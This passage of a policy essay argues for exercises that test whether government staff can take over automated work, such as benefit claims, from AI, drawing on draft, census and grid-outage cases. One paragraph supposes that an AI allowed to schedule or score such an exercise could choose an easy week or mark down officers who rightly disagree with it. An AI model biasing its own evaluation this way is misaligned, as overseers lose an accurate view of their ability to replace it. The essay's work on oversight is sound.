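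In December 2015, attackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the circuit breakers by hand, which restored power within hours. Two months later, American investigators reported that the companies were still operating under constraints. The crews evidently knew how to work the equipment, but the companies had to operate without normal control for far longer than the blackout lasted. A rehearsal that ended when power was restored would not test their ability to do that.

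### Whole offices over many years

Nearly all this research covers individuals over short periods. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment took their quiz straight after the tasks, so nobody knows whether the gap would have closed with a few weeks of ordinary work. The Japanese colonoscopy study lasted three years, which is long for this field but much shorter than a career. None of these researchers followed a workplace until everyone who had worked there without automation had left.

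Workplace data do not yet show whether people could take over from AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but mostly show them using skills they already have. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. An employer could therefore see output rise for years without finding out whether its recruits could do the work alone.

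There is even less evidence about whether practice keeps groups able to take over. Casner's pilots were tested individually, each with a co-pilot who held back advice, and the colonoscopy researchers measured what each doctor found. Staff who have each practised alone may still be slow to organise themselves when the system that routes cases between them is down.

It is also unclear how much real work people need to keep. The Polish and Japanese doctors did about half of their examinations without AI, and Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on work in each shift without saying how short. None of these studies compared people who kept 5% of the work with people who kept 50%, although that share would largely determine what it costs an office to stay in practice.

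## What an exercise for an automated government function would need

Deciding benefit claims is a good function for an exercise because each case is small and officials can correct a wrong decision on appeal. A national office, invented for this example along with its figures, receives 100,000 claims a month and leaves nearly all of them to an AI system. For each claim, the system records the application, checks the claimant's identity, collects evidence from employers, doctors and banks, decides whether she qualifies, works out the amount and writes her a letter explaining the decision. If she disagrees, she can ask the office to reconsider and then appeal to an independent tribunal.

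If a technical fault left the office without its AI for a week, the staff would need to start work at once and find the most urgent claims. A court might instead order the office to stop using the system for a year or more because it had misapplied the law. That would require reconstitution, and its success would depend on how many people could still teach the work.

### The whole job, without help

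Staff should decide real claims where they can. Practice claims, like the weapons laboratories' simulations, contain only the difficulties their writers thought to include, whereas real claimants leave out pages and contradict themselves. But an ordinary month may not include the rarest kinds of claim, such as one from somebody who has worked in three countries, so the organisers should slip in some invented claims whose answers experts have agreed beforehand.

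The exercise should cover every stage from intake to appeal. Like the rebuilding at Ise, it would then include tasks that nobody would put in a training course, such as knowing which hospital department answers letters, or wording a refusal so that a tribunal can follow it. Appeals come months after the first decision, so a two-week exercise would end before they began. The organisers could provide some half-finished cases at each stage, and follow the claims participants decide until the last appeal is over.

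Technicians should switch off the AI in every supporting tool as well as in the main system. A claims officer might make the decision herself but rely on AI to find the regulation, summarise the medical file, translate a letter and route her phone calls, just as an airline pilot who can still steer may depend on a computer to navigate. Ordinary databases can stay on if they would still work during a real failure. Technicians can't switch off AI used outside the office, and a doctor may have used it to write a report that the office receives.

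Newcomers should work beside experienced staff and decide claims themselves. Otherwise the office, like a reserve ship, could keep passing the exercise by relying on the same veterans. The organisers should set a minimum share of participants who have never decided a claim without AI, perhaps a third. They should also keep a list of everyone who has taken a claim through the whole chain. The number of people on the list and their ages would give early warning of generational loss.

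### Surprise, scoring and consequences

Nobody in the office should know when the exercise will start. Only the start can be a surprise, because a takeover that lasts for months soon becomes ordinary work. As with the reserve ships in 2019, the results should cover everyone on the list of fallback staff, including those who have moved away or forgotten their passwords. Exercises should also be rare enough that people don't leave the list to avoid them.

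Outsiders should score the exercise, because people who rate themselves may be too optimistic, as the National Guard brigades were. For benefit claims, tribunal judges or retired claims officers could read a sample of decisions without knowing whether a person or the AI had made them. They would record how many were correct, how long each decision took and whether the reasons made sense. Participants also need an after-action review that doesn't count towards the score, so they can admit mistakes.

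The AI that runs the function should not schedule or score the exercise. If it chose the date, it might pick a quiet week with simple claims, even without any bad intention, because it had been told to minimise disruption. If it did the scoring, it would mark officers against its own view of the law. An officer who was right to disagree would lose marks, and an error that the AI made consistently would never show up. Another company's AI might make the same error if it had learned from the same past decisions.

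Scoring decisions is also part of the skill. If only the AI can tell a good decision from a bad one, people have already lost much of their ability to run the office. Keeping the AI out of scheduling and scoring takes little work. Officials can draw the date by lot, and a panel of five could check 300 claims in a month if checking a claim takes as long as deciding one and each worker decides 60 a month.

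The office should publish its failures, because a bad result can lead to reform, as Nifty Nugget's did. It has less reason for secrecy than an army does, though it might delay publishing details that would help fraudsters.

Publishing the results achieves little if nobody has the authority to act on them, which was part of the trouble with Fogbank. A named official should have a budget for hiring and training, and the power to block further automation until the office passes the exercise. Managers who want more automation would then have a reason to want the office to pass honestly, as long as outsiders keep control of the scoring.

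### A drill, a takeover or a live share

The office could meet these requirements in three ways. In the invented figures below, the office needs 83 people to decide 5% of the claims if each person decides 60 a month.

| Design | What it preserves | What it misses | Staff time per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly drill: 200 people for one week | A quick start and an up-to-date list of who can help | Appeals, slow evidence, most teaching | About 4 person-years |
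| Full takeover of a region with 5% of claims, for three months every two years | The whole chain, and cooperation between teams | Practice between takeovers | About 10 person-years, plus retraining |
| Permanent live share of 5% | Current skill and a supply of teachers | Sudden growth in workload | About 83 person-years |

A yearly drill is cheap and suits a short outage. But unused skills fade within months, so someone who practises for only one week a year will probably be out of practice for most of it. Two or three shorter drills a year would be better, though they would disrupt other work more often.

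A regional takeover is closer to the rebuilding at Ise. It would reveal problems between teams, such as a post room that can't keep up with the people who request evidence. The participants would come from other jobs in the agency or from a list of former staff, as some of Ise's carpenters do. If staff stay for ten years and need two to learn the work, a two-year cycle is short enough that experienced people can teach each new group. But they would still need a refresher before starting.

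With a live share, people keep using their skills and can compare their decisions with the AI's every day. But the work may become too narrow, as it did at the Barrow shipyard. Managers may be tempted to give staff easy claims, which they finish quickly, or only the strange ones that the AI rejects. The office should choose the claims at random and add some rare ones.

A large office could reasonably combine a live share with a takeover of one region every few years. Members of the permanent team would teach the others in the takeover, which would test whether they can lead a much larger group. An office that can run only one design should probably choose the live share if it fears losing its AI for a long time, and drills if it mainly fears short outages.

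### From 5% to full capacity

At 60 claims per worker, an office with 100,000 claims a month needs about 1,667 people to run without AI. With a 5% live share, it already employs about 83 of them. If each can train three more people in six months, and the new people can then train others, the group quadruples in each six-month round. It grows from 83 to 333, then to 1,333, and reaches 1,667 during the third round, so reconstitution takes 18 months. With a 1% share, the office starts with about 17 people and needs four rounds, or two years.

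In general, let *s* be the live share, *k* the number of people each skilled worker trains in a round, and *a* the proportion of all skilled staff who leave by the end of it. After *n* rounds, the office has this fraction of the staff it needs:

*s* × [(1 + *k*)(1 − *a*)]ⁿ

The number of rounds needed to reach full capacity is therefore

*n* = ln(1/*s*) ÷ ln[(1 + *k*)(1 − *a*)],

rounded up to a whole number.

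| People each worker trains per round | Staff who leave per round | Time from a 5% share | Time from a 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 18 months | 24 months |
| 3 | 25% | 18 months | 30 months |
| 1 | None | 30 months | 42 months |
| 1 | 25% | 48 months | 72 months |

Weaker training slows rebuilding more than attrition does, and together they can extend it from 18 months to four years. If each worker trains only one other person per round and half the staff leave each round, the group never grows. An exercise should therefore measure how many people an experienced officer can actually teach at once, because the whole plan depends on that number.

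The second round is the most worrying, because 250 of the 333 teachers have only just finished their own training. Quality could drop sharply, as it did when new assemblers joined the Poseidon warhead line. The third round is easier because the office needs only 334 more people. About 111 teachers are enough to train them, so the office can choose the best.

Claimants would also suffer while the office was building up to full capacity. Even if everyone kept deciding 60 claims a month while teaching, they would get through only 630,000 of the 1.8 million claims that arrived in the 18 months. The other 1.17 million, nearly a year's worth of new claims, would still be waiting. The office therefore needs a simpler procedure for emergencies, such as a flat provisional payment to anyone who passes two or three basic tests, with corrections later. Staff would need to practise this procedure too,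 because they would use it for most claims at first.

The office could also divide the live share among more people. If 830 employees with other jobs in the agency each spent a tenth of their time on claims, they would do the work of 83 full-time staff. If they were skilled enough, they could all switch to claims full time in an emergency and immediately handle half the workload. But each would decide only about six claims a month in normal times, and nobody knows whether that is enough practice. The office could find out by giving some people six claims a month and others 60, and having the outside scorers compare their work after a year.

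### Fifty years on standby

The United States has kept the military draft, a large government function, on standby since it last drafted anyone in 1973. The Selective Service System, which would run a new draft, keeps a register of men aged 18 to 25. Its budget is about $30 million a year, according to ABC News' *What to know about the automatic system to register young men* (2026). Someone who worked on the last draft at 25 is now about 78, so the agency has had to preserve the function almost entirely through plans, records and exercises.

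The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, tested those plans in a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through a scenario. The agency's planning standard is 100,000 new soldiers within 193 days. Seck reports the results for four teams in *Social media among many barriers to bringing back a draft, report says*. The team with the most favourable assumptions took 211 days, the one with realistic assumptions took 402, and the one with the worst took 1,336. The fourth team, which had to assume that the government had abolished the agency and was restarting it, took 223 days.

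That last result appears to weaken the case for standby, because abolishing the agency seems to have added only 12 days compared with the best case. But the teams worked from different assumptions, such as how the public would respond, so the difference can't be attributed to the agency alone. The figures are also estimates from a discussion, in which nobody had to find offices, hire clerks or post letters. The exercise suggests that public cooperation could matter more than the agency's readiness.

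CNAS's *Back to the Drafting Board* (2024) reports that the United States had not tested its ability to mobilise a draft in more than 50 years, and that no single office was fully responsible for making one work. It recommends a large exercise across the government at least every two years. Congress had already ordered the Department of Defense to hold an exercise that included the draft by the end of fiscal year 2023. In 2026 the department still had not done so, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Selective Service war gaming a 'special skills' draft*. The order evidently needed a penalty for ignoring it.

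The agency does hold smaller exercises. In January 2026 it ran a war game in which the first people drafted might include welders, mariners and computer technicians. Its public materials describe a random lottery among young men, and Congress has authorised planning for a separate draft of skilled workers only in health care. Responsible Statecraft obtained only one of the scenarios, so the others may have been more conventional. But an exercise can keep people busy without preserving the function that the law describes. Responsible Statecraft also reports that nobody has audited the register since 1982.

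The Selective Service System's exercises should improve under its *Fiscal Year 2026-2030 Strategic Plan* (2026), which calls for four a year, building up from tabletop to full scale, with outside evaluation through the Army War College. The agency wants a rating of "Trained" or higher on 75% of exercises in 2026 and 90% from 2028. This target gives it a reason to choose exercises it can pass, so the evaluators should have some say in how difficult the exercises are.

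Meanwhile, the agency is automating the part of its work that it still does every day. A law of December 2025 requires it to register men automatically, using data from other federal agencies, from about 18 December 2026. The agency plans to end all its manual compliance work by fiscal year 2027 and has cut its staff to the target size a year early. Its plan has no target for registering people by hand if the data feeds fail. Having staff trace and register a few men themselves, as part of their regular work, would be an inexpensive precaution.

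The new system may well miss its deadline. Hasbrouck (2026) reports in *Selective Service Withdraws Proposed Rules for ‘Automatic’ Draft Registration* that the agency withdrew its proposed rules from White House review on 23 July. Hasbrouck campaigns against the draft and went to prison for organising resistance to registration, so he has an interest in portraying the system as a failure. But in mid-October the Selective Service System's home page still asked men to register themselves. A campaign group's flyer, *Automatic Registration for a Military Draft?!* (2026), says the agency had published no details of the programme by 27 November. If the agency misses the deadline, it will need its old procedure for longer than planned, even though it will have begun to dismantle that procedure.

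### Rehearsals for the census

The United States counts its whole population every ten years, and the Census Bureau rehearses parts of the count in between. Planning for the 2030 census runs from 2019 to 2033, so each census overlaps with the next, and people who worked on one can help plan another. But the bureau's field tests are mainly for trying new methods, and a test that drops the old methods does little to keep staff practiced in them.

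The latest test was much smaller than the bureau had planned. GAO's *2030 Census* (2026) found that the test had shrunk from six sites to two and that the bureau had dropped seven of 19 planned activities and reduced three more. Hiring goals fell by more than 90%. The Department of Commerce, which oversees the bureau, had reviewed the plan and narrowed its focus to a few priorities, above all a trial of postal workers as census takers. GAO asked the department to explain the change but had received no answer by May.

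Cutting a rehearsal can cause trouble years later. Before the 2020 census, the bureau reduced its testing of a new way to submit data electronically for group quarters (places such as dormitories and nursing homes), and then had difficulty with it during the census. In 2026 it dropped another group-quarters feature from the test, the option to respond online. The Census Project's *It's Not a Good Weather Report for Census 2030* (2026) points out that the government also cancelled field tests before 2020. The group lobbies for a well-funded census, but GAO's account supports its complaint. Rehearsals seem easy to cut because the damage appears several budgets later, when other people may be in charge.

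The test also shows how hard it can be for outsiders to watch an exercise. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Oversight Issues Observed During the 2026 Census Test* (2026) describes the trial in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where 20 mail carriers interviewed households on their delivery routes. In June the Postal Service refused to let the inspectors observe the carriers. It relented in August, and the inspectors went out with them in the eleventh week of a thirteen-week operation.

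Even the bureau's supervisors could not see the carriers' hours or their notes on each case. The agreement between the two agencies made the supervisors responsible for monitoring the carriers but did not clearly explain how. For a benefits office, the organisers should settle the scorers' access in writing before the exercise begins, including access to contractors and other agencies that handle part of the work.

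The bureau's staff also fell by 16% between January and October 2025, from 13,312 to 11,119. The bureau began assessing which skills it lacked, then paused the assessment. GAO warned that the results might arrive only after the bureau had hired and trained its staff for 2030. Commerce agreed that the bureau should determine its staffing needs in time and test the features it had dropped, but whether this happens won't be clear until the next census is designed.

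### Rules for taking over from AI

Governments already have some rules about people stepping in for AI, though they mostly concern individual decisions. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI that assesses eligibility for public benefits as high-risk and calls for overseers with the training and authority to override or stop it. In April 2025, the White House budget office told US federal agencies to offer human review and appeals for high-impact AI where appropriate, and to have a fail-safe where practicable.

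Neither set of rules specifies how many people must be able to do the work without AI. An office might comply by having a few well-trained overseers and a way to stop the system, but be unable to handle the 100,000 claims that arrive in the month after a shutdown. Similarly, the right to a human appeal is worth little if the official who hears the appeal has only ever read the AI's reasoning.

Legislators could require agencies to demonstrate that they can take over automated functions. The legal duty to practise nuclear weapons design is a partial model, but it sets no interval for completing a prototype. A better law would set an interval and a standard, with an automatic consequence for failure, such as a freeze on further automation.

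### What it would cost claimants and taxpayers

If a claims officer costs $80,000 a year, again an invented figure, the 83 needed for a live share would cost about $6.7 million, compared with $133 million for the full 1,667. The office would keep about 95% of the salary savings from automation. A finance ministry could still object that it is paying for work a machine would do for almost nothing. It would be right in any year when the machine works, just as money spent on a reserve ship is wasted in any year without a war.

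The office would get something for its money even in those years. If its staff decide 5,000 randomly chosen claims each month, before seeing the AI's answers, and the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, about 50 of those claims will contain an AI error. The staff will miss some of these errors and make others of their own, but the office could look for errors in the claims where the staff and the AI disagree.

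Claimants have a better reason to object, because they have not agreed to take part and may be short of rent while a person takes three weeks over a decision that the AI makes in a minute. The office can reduce the harm by keeping the AI's decision sealed and issuing it if the staff miss a deadline. If the staff and the AI disagree, the claimant could receive the more generous amount until a senior officer settles the case. These measures would cost some money in overpayments and make the exercise slightly less realistic, since staff would know that the office would issue the AI's decision if they were late.

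Exercises can also annoy the public. The 2026 census test used a questionnaire that took about 40 minutes to complete online, compared with 10 minutes for the 2020 census. *Confusion and suspicion over 2026 census test questions in South Carolina city* (Schneider, 2026) describes residents who found the questionnaire confusing, intrusive or both. A benefits office running an exercise should therefore ask claimants only for what they would have to provide anyway, and tell them that a person may decide their claim.

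Unequal treatment is harder to avoid. Two people in identical circumstances might get different answers because a human decided one claim and the AI decided the other. Choosing claims at random at least gives everyone the same risk, and both people have the same right of appeal. A regional takeover is less fair, because everyone in one area bears the delay. The office should rotate the region and bring in extra staff for the first few weeks. It shouldn't rely on claimants to volunteer, since people with complicated lives might be the least likely to agree.

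The work may also become too much for people. Once an AI decides claims, legislators can write rules that no official could apply, such as a payment that changes every week with the income of each member of a household. Applying may also become easier, so that more people apply. If the number of claims doubled and each took a person twice as long, the office would need 6,667 people instead of 1,667. A live share staffed by the same 83 people would shrink from 5% to 1.25%, and reaching full capacity would take four rounds instead of three.

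The exercise can reveal this early if the scorers publish how many claims a worker can decide in a month. When the number falls, the office can enlarge the live share or simplify the rules. It could also test every proposed change on the live share and adopt only those that people can apply or that have a simpler rule to fall back on. This would rule out some useful policies that only a machine can administer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how badly a failure would hurt claimants, and it would probably hurt people who live on benefits a great deal.

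### An office that no longer needs people

Managers may stop investing in human skill even before they automate a task. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, call this anticipatory disinvestment. If everyone expects AI to take over a task, employers have little reason to teach it and workers have little reason to spend years learning it. A live share of claims decided by people would have the same trouble attracting recruits if the work seemed obsolete. The office could make this work a normal step towards senior posts, so that the people who later manage the AI have decided claims themselves.

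Good results can hide the loss of skill. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) uses the term "capability masking" for the mistake of treating an AI's output as proof that an organisation still has the ability behind it. Managers then hire fewer people, and beginners get less training. Rohde's argument is conceptual and draws mainly on software development, so it doesn't show how often this happens in government. But it is a good reason to count the people who can do the work separately from the claims the office completes.

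Kulveit and colleagues' larger worry is that institutions may stop serving people they no longer depend on. States have needed their citizens' labour, taxes and military service, so they have had to offer something in return. If AI replaces that labour, this pressure weakens, and voters may lose influence too. This could happen without any AI seeking power. In a benefits office, staff who think a new rule is cruel can complain, work slowly, resign or talk to a journalist. Ministers have to take some account of these staff, who would be gone if AI ran the office.

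An exercise only partly answers this worry. Eighty-three people who handle 5% of the claims have little leverage, because the office could dismiss them and the AI would absorb their work the same day, but they would still make it possible to change course. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes dependence on AI from permanent disempowerment, which also requires that people have no realistic way to regain their influence. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how that might happen. Institutions treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and bypass it, people lose the ability to judge, and eventually nobody can contest what the machines decide. Having people handle a live share of the claims interrupts that sequence, because some of them can still say what a correct decision would have been.

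These accounts are speculative. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. The case for an exercise doesn't rely on that assumption, because if progress stalls or a system proves faulty, the office will need its staff to do the work the machine can't.

Automatic draft registration is a small example of a state coming to need less cooperation from its people. Until now, American men have mostly had to register themselves or agree to be registered when applying for something like a driving licence, and millions have not done so. *Automatic Registration for a Military Draft?!*, a paper by campaigners, argues that this has made a draft practically impossible. Automatic registration would remove that obstacle, though a draft would still need people to turn up.

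To preserve a real choice, the exercise should include the decision to switch the AI off. The minister or senior official who would give that order in a crisis should weigh the evidence herself and give the order in the exercise too, against the advice of some of her staff. Otherwise an office could have enough trained people to take over but no leader who had practised deciding that they should.
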